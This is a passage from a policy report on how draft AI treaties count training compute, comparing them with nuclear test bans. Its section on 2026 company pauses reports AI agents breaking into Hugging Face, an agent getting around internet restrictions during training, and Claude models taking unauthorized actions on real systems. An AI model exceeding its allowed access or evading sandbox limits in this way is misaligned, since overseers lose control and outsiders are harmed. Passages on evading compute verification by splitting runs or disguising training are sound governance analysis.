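where L is the quantity that training reduces, T the number of tokens, p the probability that the model gives to a token, and w that token's weight. In pre-training every token has a weight of 1. In fine-tuning the tokens of the answer have a weight of 1 and those of the question 0. In reinforcement learning a failed attempt has a weight of 0, and a successful one has a weight of 1 divided by the share of attempts that succeeded. If a quarter succeed, each success has a weight of 4.

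Since only the weights and the source of the text differ, a developer can mix all three kinds of training in one batch. Song and colleagues tried this with a 124-million-parameter model. They pre-trained it on 20 billion tokens, added worked solutions to logic puzzles towards the end, and kept including them during reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained other models on the same material in separate stages. The best mixed models solved more puzzles, including puzzles larger than any in their training, and forgot less of their general pre-training before reinforcement learning began.

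The staged reference model was more accurate than the mixed models before reinforcement learning and less accurate afterwards. A test given between stages can therefore be misleading about which model will end up more capable.

The experiments were small, and the best mixture varied with the task. Song and colleagues also expect that adapting a finished model to a new task will still need a separate stage. But if large developers adopt the method, a rule that treats pre-training differently from reinforcement learning would have to divide the computation within a single step.

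### Continual updating, merging and distillation

A company with many users can collect their ratings and corrections and train its model on them every night. Such training has no planned end, and the attempts are answers that the company was already selling. Suppose a service uses a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, and writes a trillion tokens a day. It then trains on the most useful 1 percent. Over a year the updates take

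6 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ × 365 ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP,

while writing all the answers takes

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10¹² × 365 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If every answer counts as a candidate for training, the total is about 34 times as large as the updates alone. One could instead count only the answers that the company kept, or treat all answers as ordinary service. The counting period also matters, because a daily count would stay small however long the updating continued.

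Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, usually ones that share an ancestor. In the simplest version, the developer averages each pair of corresponding parameters. This takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.3 × 10¹² for a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, which is less than a trillionth of the operations used to pre-train it. Merging changes every parameter that differs between the models, but it uses no training data and involves no training in the usual sense.

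The computation used to make a merged model also has no single obvious total. If two companies each add 10²³ FLOP to a copy of DeepSeek-V3 and then merge the results, the total is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the shared pre-training is counted once, or 6.8 × 10²⁴ if it is counted twice.

Distillation makes it hard to say where a model's training began. During post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning abilities to V3 from its R1 series of models, but V3's published costs don't list the training of R1. Epoch AI similarly leaves open whether the training of a larger model that generates data for a smaller one should count toward the smaller model's total. If it should, the training of any models that the larger model itself learned from might count too.

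Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation because it requires a stronger model to learn from, and the new model usually cannot surpass its teacher. Distillation is therefore more useful for catching up with the most capable models than for overtaking them.

### More computation at the time of use

A model can also perform better without any change to its parameters if its user pays for more computation per answer. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and submit the best. If it solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is

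1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%.

This helps only if someone can recognize the correct answer, which is easier with a mathematical proof or a computer program than with legal advice.

Ord used OpenAI's published test results to compare reinforcement learning with using more computation per answer. He found that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from using 100 times as much per answer. The developer pays for the extra training only once, but longer answers cost more every time. Ord expects most future gains from reinforcement learning to depend on longer answers, and therefore on higher running costs.

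Such gains could undermine a limit on training compute, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors restraints on AI development. If a permitted model became dangerous when run for long enough, governments would also have to monitor its use. The limit would not necessarily fail, though, because large amounts of extra computation might still require big data centers that inspectors already watch.

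The answers a model produces in use can also become training data. A developer can have a model make 16 attempts at each of many problems, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. The model then becomes more likely to succeed at the first attempt, so a gain that once required repeated attempts at each problem becomes permanent. The 16 attempts may look like ordinary use until the developer decides to train on them. Barnett notes that today's sharp distinction between training and use may blur as methods change.

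### Training at many sites

Developers can spread a training run over several data centers that exchange results to train one model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in these methods to let many data centers act as one. They think developers would normally still prefer a few large sites, but that a state hiding a forbidden run might accept the inconvenience of using many small ones.

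Reinforcement learning can already be split between sites, because the chips that generate attempts at a task need not be the ones that update the model's parameters. A company could rent computers in one country to generate the attempts and do the updates in another. Neither site's operator would necessarily know the size of the whole project, and the site that does most of the computation might never update a parameter.

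Scher and Thiergart propose that data centers keep a registry of what their chips do and show inspectors that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Their report focuses on pre-training, but they acknowledge that international rules may later have to cover post-training and use. If there were many sites, inspectors would also have to combine the registries and work out which entries belonged to the same model.

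## Draft treaties and company pauses, 2025 and 2026

Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would ban the largest training runs, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training. The drafts set limits in FLOP, but the limits differ by a factor of up to a thousand and do not all cover the same computation. The companies described the paused training by its method, purpose or risk.

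### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that such a system, if built with anything like present methods, would cause human extinction, and they think the halt might have to last decades. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

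Article I of the draft forbids states from developing superintelligence or permitting activities that "materially advance" toward it. On its own, that wording would cause as much argument as "nuclear explosion" has. The draft therefore requires the parties to presume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A government could not defend a forbidden run by claiming a harmless purpose. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions similarly avoided arguments about intent by counting every explosion at a weapon test site as a weapon test.

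The limits apply to a "training run", which the draft defines as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by learning or search. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and large searches for good training settings if they update parameters. A process therefore counts as training from its first change to a parameter, which is the closest thing training has to a natural boundary.

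The draft defines pre-training as the run that first optimizes a model's parameters on large datasets, before any adaptation to a particular task or field. Even reinforcement learning counts as pre-training if it comes before such adaptation. Post-training is any run after pre-training. The draft also counts all training of models that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training, even if that training continues pre-training on general data.

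The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and the prohibited level, a government must report the run in advance and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Monitors may then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities or behavior worry them.

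The draft also has a rule against lowering the count by changing number formats. Chips can calculate with shorter or longer numbers, and shorter ones take less work. A developer must report the higher of two figures, the number of operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic. If equivalence scales with the length of the numbers, as it does in the draft's measure of chip capacity, 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers count as 10²⁴, while 10²⁴ operations on 32-bit numbers count as 2 × 10²⁴.

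The coalition's technical body would maintain an "AI Technique Whitelist", and runs that need approval could use only the methods on it. Inspectors would check the code against the list to keep out algorithms invented after the agreement took effect. The technical body could also grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exempted run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

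### Who may change the numbers

The technical body can change the limits, but it answers to an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either member can veto the body's decisions, and the council acts only by consensus. If delay would endanger security, the director-general may change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

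*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same training limits but a council of fifteen. A majority of the council could change the limits over American or Chinese objections, and exemptions needed a two-thirds vote. If the agency did not answer a request to train within thirty days, the developer could go ahead unless the agency had asked for more time. The later draft requires written approval and gives the two leading AI powers more control.

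That control probably makes the agreement more acceptable to both governments, but it also makes the limits harder to lower. If algorithms improve and one government wants to reduce the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, the other can block the change by withholding its consent. The test ban's negotiators faced a related problem in Geneva, where the nuclear powers could not agree on a permitted yield. The draft improves on the test ban by providing a body that can settle technical definitions without amending the treaty.

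### Why the limits are so low

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by MIRI, estimates that a training run at the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about a million dollars. The limit is below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, although MIRI does not think current leading models are dangerous in the sense that concerns it. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but developers can measure these only after training, when it might be too late.

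Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so MIRI recommends a wide margin. It compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. The margin also has to allow for better algorithms. By an estimate that MIRI cites, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and more recent data suggest a faster decline. If an agreement took two years to come into force, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could by then match one that originally took

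3² × 10²⁴ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the same rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, the largest that needs no approval, would match an original run of 10²⁴ after about four years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into algorithms. They note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

The research restrictions bring back the wording problem that the numerical limits were meant to solve. Governments would have to decide which work advances AI towards superintelligence and which serves only a safe, specialized use, and they could not settle that by counting FLOP. The draft also lets the director-general change the boundary in an emergency. The whitelist creates a smaller version of the same problem, since inspectors must judge whether a modified algorithm is still the approved one.

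### Whether a number prevents disputes

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps, which are common in international agreements, prevent disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". Their example is the 1974 treaty's limit of 150 kilotons. They add that such precedents show that governments can adopt a measure, but not that it will work for AI.

The 1974 treaty supports part of this argument. Because it set a numerical limit, the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to discuss what made a test too large, but they argued for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded that limit. FLOP limits could lead to similar arguments about measurement. MIRI acknowledges that counting operations still involves technical ambiguities and needs a more precise definition.

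The draft leaves some of these ambiguities open. Article IV applies the limits to each training run, but the accompanying notes describe them as limits on the total operations used to train an AI. Neither the definitions nor Article IV has a rule for adding successive runs together.

The text and notes also differ over post-training. Article IV prohibits every post-training run above 10²³ FLOP, but the notes explain that this limit is meant for models created before the agreement. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then uses 2 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning. Article IV forbids the reinforcement learning run, but the notes suggest that the developer may do it if inspectors approve, because the total of 7 × 10²³ is below the general limit. Drafters could fix this with a few words. Until they did, two governments could disagree about whether the run was lawful.

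The limit on post-training matters for old models because developers have already released the parameters of many powerful ones. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They do not think governments could stop people from using these models, but they believe governments could prevent large modifications. Thomson Reuters used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train Qwen3.5 further, which would have been more than four times the limit if the company had done it in a single run.

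A broader objection is that the important gains may no longer come from training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws largely assume that larger pre-training runs are the path to more advanced AI, while companies were turning to methods such as longer reasoning at the time of use. The MIRI draft addresses this only in part. It counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but it sets no FLOP limit on use, and its definition of methods for creating leading models excludes methods that do not change parameters, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues reply that governments should act before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, because controls on use would be more invasive.

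The draft's supporters also respond to the fear that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They accept that the monitoring could be abused, but argue that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more, since perhaps one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This comparison depends on whether superintelligence is near. A reader who doubts that it is would give more weight to the immediate drawbacks, which the supporters admit include lost benefits from AI and the end of the American lead.

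### Other proposals, other counts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify limits. These four include *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues), and a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten record them. An H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

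| Proposal | Training banned above | Separate rule for post-training | Computing speed banned above | Licensing or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | banned above 10²³ FLOP | no limit | 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | no limit | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | license for changes that increase abilities | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ per second |
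| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | none | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ per second |

The first proposal would make DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, which used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, illegal. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would not require a license for that total, but both would require one for the speed of DeepSeek's roughly 2,000 chips, which could together perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If outside guesses of 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5's pre-training are right, that run would also have been within Miotti's and Aguirre's limits on total computation. Its developer would still have needed permission, and under Miotti's speed limit the run would have taken at least 11 months.

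The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less definite than the table suggests. They describe 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it "triggers higher scrutiny" in those proposals rather than a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so he may know that the group intended a prohibition, but the wording does not establish one.

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to base the limit on computation rather than tests of dangerous abilities, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would still use tests to update the limit. If a new model matched an older one's performance with less computation, an expert panel could lower the limit. They want regulators to be able to do this quickly, with a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

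Most developers would reach Miotti's speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second before they reached a limit on total computation. A cluster training at that speed would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit applies to running a model, so it would restrict heavy use of computation per answer, which training limits miss.

Miotti's post-training rule has no numerical threshold. A developer needs a license if a modification increases a model's abilities, even if the change uses too little compute to exceed a FLOP limit. But the developer may not know whether it needs a license until after making the change.

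Aguirre sets out the most inclusive counting rule in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*. He would count every computation that could have affected a model's output, including data preparation. A fine-tuned model's total would include the original model's computation, and a distilled model's total would include that of the model it learned from. If a company trained a small model on text written by DeepSeek-V3, the small model's total would include V3's training, which the European Commission leaves out.

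This closes the gap for distillation but makes the total harder to establish. Aguirre's count goes back through each model's training data until it reaches a point where a person has "provided a significant change to the input". Public text now includes a lot of AI writing, often lightly edited by people. A developer would have to decide which edits were significant and trace the remaining text to the models that wrote it, whose training computation might be secret.

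Under another exception, if a developer trains several models and discards some "on the basis of human judgment", the discarded ones do not count. Suppose a company makes ten runs of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and keeps the best model. If a person chooses it, the total is 2 × 10²⁶. If a program chooses it, all ten runs appear to count under the general rule, for a total of 2 × 10²⁷, twice Aguirre's limit. It is unclear whether the discarded runs would count if a person merely approved the program's choice.

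### Finding a forbidden run

A low limit gives more protection if everyone obeys it, but it is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A center with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. They caution that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

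Each H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the proposed limits if the chips ran at half that speed.

| Cluster | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 chips | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years | 640 years |
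| 1,000 chips | 2.3 days | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 chips | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6 years |

A hidden data center with 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's general limit in less than a month but could not realistically reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The MIRI draft therefore requires every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility, though MIRI admits that such small clusters probably cannot be monitored reliably.

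It points out that 16 chips would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming they always run at peak speed. But they could reach the post-training limit in 73 days. Even at half speed, someone could carry out a forbidden modification in five months on a cluster small enough to stay outside the monitoring system.

### Why an early study of verification stopped at pre-training

Scher and Thiergart, writing about verification before the MIRI draft, analyzed training limits only for large pre-training runs. They would have preferred to consider all dangerous training and use, but thought people understood the dangers too poorly to say what an inspector should look for. They used the size of a pre-training run as a substitute because it could be measured and laws already used compute thresholds.

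They expected the substitute to fail eventually, because substantial danger "will likely originate from post-training or inference on already-trained models" and because better algorithms would allow dangerous runs with less computation. The study therefore shows how inspectors might enforce a limit on one long run, but not how they would enforce a comprehensive training ban.

One of its most promising methods has the same restriction. Inspectors would divide a data center into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. Text could still pass in and out, so the pods could answer users' questions. But the connections between pods would be too slow for the much larger stream of corrections that chips exchange during pre-training, so the pods could not efficiently train one large model together.

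A pod could still do a good deal of post-training alone. At half of peak speed, 128 H100 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 18 days. Other pods could help with reinforcement learning by generating attempts, since attempts at many tasks are text, which slow connections can carry. But those pods would need updated parameters from time to time, and the slow connections would delay them, so the method would hinder reinforcement learning across pods without preventing it.

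Scher and Thiergart also considered measuring the chips' power draw to tell whether they were training a model or running one. They judged that many such tests would be easy to evade, for example by slowing training by 20 percent so that it resembles ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a developer would not need to disguise the chips that generate attempts, because they do the same work as in ordinary use.

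### OpenAI's pauses

Companies made the first large pauses, after their own systems had attacked outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI had also found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

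When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it was still carrying out smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It was using the smaller runs to test its safeguards before allowing its largest planned reinforcement learning run to proceed.

OpenAI separately required its strictest security for any work with Astra or models specialized in hacking and defense. It kept many of those workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and planned to move safety research first. The pause ended for each workload, whatever its size, when it met a security standard.

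OpenAI's descriptions of the August pause do not match exactly. The company later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's, which could cover more than reinforcement learning. In August it had called the largest run "planned", which suggests the run had not begun, but *Path to Astra* says OpenAI "restarted" it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Under a training ban, it would matter whether a state had postponed a run or interrupted one.

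OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run had got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, and tool use means letting it operate other software, such as a web browser.

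The sentence can be read two ways. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of these models. If it applies to all three activities, training without tools could continue. News reports described the announcement as a pause in training OpenAI's latest models, which fits the first reading better. The words "defined broadly" suggest that OpenAI wanted to avoid loopholes, but an outsider would need the definition to know whether a model that searched a stored set of documents was using a tool. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

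### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a faulty setup at an outside testing company had let the models reach the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access.

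At the end of August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also stopped using "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments with those models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). An environment is the set of tasks and tools a model practices with, so Anthropic could stop using the ones it considered riskier and continue training the same model on other tasks.

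Press accounts differed over how much training Anthropic had paused. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had "paused training of unreleased models", which would be a much broader pause than the one Axios described, in only some training environments. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* repeats the Axios description. The narrower account is more plausible because both Axios and OODA Loop distinguish the environments that had restarted from those still on hold.

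Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning by the time of the announcement. Some high-risk environments were still on hold pending employee review or better monitoring tools. The company had also restarted its internal tests, but its post gave no date for lifting the pause on outside tests, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*.

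None of these descriptions of the companies' pauses uses a FLOP figure. The companies' immediate aim was to stop models from learning or practicing dangerous behavior, and a FLOP limit would have served that aim poorly because a small run in a badly secured environment could be riskier than a large one without tools. Their terms were workable because each company set its own rule, applied it and decided when to lift it.

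Outsiders had little opportunity to verify the August pauses. The public learned of them only after OpenAI's two weeks were over and Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI had told the US government about its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but that notice alone did not verify the delay. The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* notes that Anthropic planned to let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, review its incidents from inside the company. That review would cover what the models had done, not whether training had stopped.

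The companies were also free to change their commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but Axios reports that it withdrew the promise in February 2026. It now says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The evaluators could learn far more than satellite images or company announcements reveal, but to judge whether a company had kept a promised pause, they would also need to know which environments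 counted as "higher-risk" and what "tool-use" included.

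## Disputed training cases beside their test-ban counterparts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement is specific enough to apply to individual training runs. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve any other run above 10²² FLOP. This section applies that wording to six hypothetical runs, most of which resemble cases that governments have already disputed in nuclear testing.

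### A small fine-tune of a large model

Suppose a company downloads DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, and fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10²² FLOP. The original training was larger than the draft allows, but it came before the agreement. The draft counts all later training of an old model as post-training, and the fine-tuning uses half of the post-training limit. The company may go ahead if it reports the run in advance, uses only whitelisted methods and gets both inspectors' approval.

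A government that wanted to stop the run could cite a note in which Scher and colleagues describe the limits as applying to "the total operations used to train an AI". The total here would be 3.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the general limit. This argument is weak, because it would forbid any further training of DeepSeek-V3 and make the separate post-training limit useless for the models its drafters had in mind. But either inspector can still withhold approval, and the draft does not restrict the grounds.

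The hydronuclear experiments of 1960 and 1961 also raised the question of whether a ban covers very small amounts of an activity. American officials approved them because the yields would stay below one pound of TNT and the work served safety. A company could make a similar case for its fine-tune, since developers often fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, but the draft's numbers make that argument unnecessary.

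The parallel does not extend to effects. A nuclear yield of 180 grams does little damage, but a model given a small fine-tune keeps nearly everything it gained from earlier training. Klyman and Piliero (2024), who argue against copying nuclear policy in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Thomson Reuters's adjustment of Qwen3.5's values lowered the model's score on adversarial safety tests, yet it took only about a twentieth of the computation at which the draft requires a report.

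An unapproved fine-tune would also be hard to notice. The draft allows up to 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. By its estimate, these chips need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, so they could finish this run in about 37 days.

### Twelve runs that add up

The company now carries out twelve post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each starting from the model that the previous run produced. The total is

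12 × 9 × 10²² = 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Each run is below the post-training limit, but together they use almost eleven times that limit and slightly more than the general one.

The draft has no general rule for adding runs together, but its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings. A batch of trial runs can therefore count as one. The definition also includes some training done in stages. Given these provisions, a government could argue that twelve planned runs are a single process.

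The company could reasonably reply that the treaty allows it to split up its training. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits, but repeating an ordinary method twelve times is not research into a new one. Article V forbids governments from splitting up clusters of chips to escape monitoring, so the drafters had thought of splitting hardware, yet they wrote no similar rule for training.

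Inspectors could stop the series by refusing a later run, but they would not have that chance if the company kept each run below 10²² FLOP. Twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP total 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the post-training limit, and 16 unmonitored chips could complete them in about 79 days.

American and Soviet negotiators decided which explosions to count together by how close they were in time and distance. That would not work for training runs, because a developer that waits a year between runs still gets a model with all the training from both.

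A rule for training would have to follow the parameters instead. From the day the agreement takes effect, it could count runs together whenever one starts from parameters that another produced. A company might then break the limit unknowingly by fine-tuning a model that others had trained almost to the maximum, so developers would need a register of each model's training. The coalition's technical body could keep one for runs above 10²² FLOP, because it may request copies of those models, but it would not learn of smaller runs.

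If twelve companies in different countries each did one run, inspectors might see every run and still miss the total. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI policy, Daley (2026) treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a hidden cluster.

### Old models and new ones

The draft prohibits using 5 × 10²³ FLOP to continue pre-training an old model, because that is five times the post-training limit. If the developer instead starts from random parameters, with the same data and computation, the run counts as pre-training. It is then half the general limit, and inspectors may approve it.

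The distinction makes sense for DeepSeek-V3, whose total would rise to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but less for a small model pre-trained with 10²¹ FLOP before the agreement. The small model's total would be only 5.01 × 10²³ FLOP, but the run would still be illegal, and the developer would have to discard the old model and start again.

Governments could also disagree about which models are old. A developer might be halfway through pre-training when the agreement takes effect, or might enlarge an old model by adding new, random parameters. Another might use an old model to generate the training text for a new one. The new model would start from random parameters and so qualify as new, although much of its ability came from the old one. The technical body could prevent this by leaving such distillation off its whitelist, since the draft includes data generation among the methods the list can cover.

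The closest test-ban counterpart is the American and Soviet rule of the 1970s that used location to separate weapon tests from peaceful explosions. Like the draft's rule on old models, it relied on a fact about the activity rather than on the activity's purpose.

An explosion's location was easier to establish than a model's origin. A foreign government could compare a seismic signal with a map, but to learn where a model came from it would need the starting file and the training code, which inspectors would see only for declared runs. However, the rule about old models has a better physical basis than the one about test sites. An explosion is the same on either side of a test site's boundary, whereas an old model contains the results of training that a new one has not had.

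### Whether attempts count

A developer trains an old model further with reinforcement learning, using 6 × 10²² FLOP to update its parameters. The model generates four tokens for each one it trains on, which takes another 8 × 10²² FLOP. A judge model of the same size then reads all the attempts.

| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 6 × 10²² | allowed with approval |
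| Updates and attempts | 1.4 × 10²³ | prohibited |
| Updates, attempts and scoring | 2.2 × 10²³ | prohibited |

The draft defines a training run as a "computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and gives reinforcement learning as an example. Reinforcement learning needs attempts to learn from, so the natural reading of the definition includes generating them. The developer could answer that generating an attempt changes no parameters and is the same computation as answering a customer. This defense would be stronger if another company had generated the attempts months earlier and sold them as data.

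After 1974, American officials likewise accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit, based on yield estimates that others calculated differently. But the two governments agreed on what yield meant and lacked only a reliable way to measure it from abroad. Instruments at the test sites solved that problem. Inspectors at a data center could have perfect records of every chip and still disagree about which operations to count.

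AI developers also have to predict a training run's total compute, much as nuclear designers have to predict an explosion's yield. Unlike the 1974 treaty, the draft has no allowance for slight, unintended breaches, although a developer cannot know exactly how long its model's attempts will be. An overshoot in training would at least be easier to correct, because a run, unlike an explosion, can be halted partway through. A government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the technical body may later let it resume.

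### Training without an end

A service might train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 every night on 10 billion tokens from its own answers. Each night's updates would take about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If each night is a separate run, the company never has to report anything. If the updates form one run, they pass the reporting level on the fifth night and the post-training limit on the 46th. The draft does not specify when a run ends, so the service could be either unregulated or illegal.

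The reporting rules make it hard to treat the service as one run. A developer must hand over all the training data and an estimate of the total computation before training starts, but the answers it will train on next month do not exist yet. The technical body may approve small changes to a training procedure in advance, but an unlimited supply of new data would hardly count as a small change. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to call each night's training a new run.

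No dispute under the test ban closely resembles this one. A power reactor also runs continuously and would exceed any limit on total yield almost at once, but the treaty does not restrict it because a steady release of energy is not an explosion. The word "training", unlike "explosion", covers slow processes too. A reactor's energy leaves as heat and electricity, while the effects of each night's training stay in the model.

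An annual limit of 10²³ FLOP would permit 45 nights of updates a year, but the model could keep improving year after year. It might be better for the technical body to approve a few months of updates at a time and test the model before approving more. The draft already lets the body evaluate models trained within the limits.

### Small runs that predict large ones

Developers often train a series of small models, measure how performance improves with computation, and use the trend to predict how a larger model will perform. Suppose a laboratory trains ten models with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP each to plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each experiment is below the reporting level, so Article IV allows it without oversight. But if the laboratory is looking for the best settings, the ten may count as one search of 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would need approval.

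The experiments might also be illegal as research. Article VIII restricts improvements to training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the computation it needs. The laboratory could say it was only measuring how an existing method behaves, but another government could reply that such measurements show how to train better models, as Shen and colleagues' experiments with small models did. The draft leaves these decisions to a Research Controls division, which may interpret and change the categories of restricted research.

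Small training runs under a ban on large ones would closely resemble subcritical experiments under the test ban. In both cases, scientists use a small permitted experiment to learn about a large forbidden one, and their predictions are more reliable if they have data from before the ban. The United States has such data from its past nuclear tests. Companies that had completed the largest training runs before an agreement would have a similar advantage, and latecomers could object, as India did to the test ban, that the agreement preserves it.

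A subcritical experiment stays below the physical threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction, whereas a small training run differs from a large one only in scale. The United States reads the test ban as permitting weapons research that involves no nuclear explosion, but the draft AI agreement restricts research according to what it would achieve. In that respect the draft is closer to the 2017 treaty that forbids states to develop nuclear weapons.

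Small runs would matter more if developers expected the limit to end. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers confident an agreement will expire on a fixed date could use the time to prepare for a rapid expansion. President Clinton made similar preparation a condition of his support for the test ban, insisting that the United States keep its ability to resume testing.

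### How far the comparison holds

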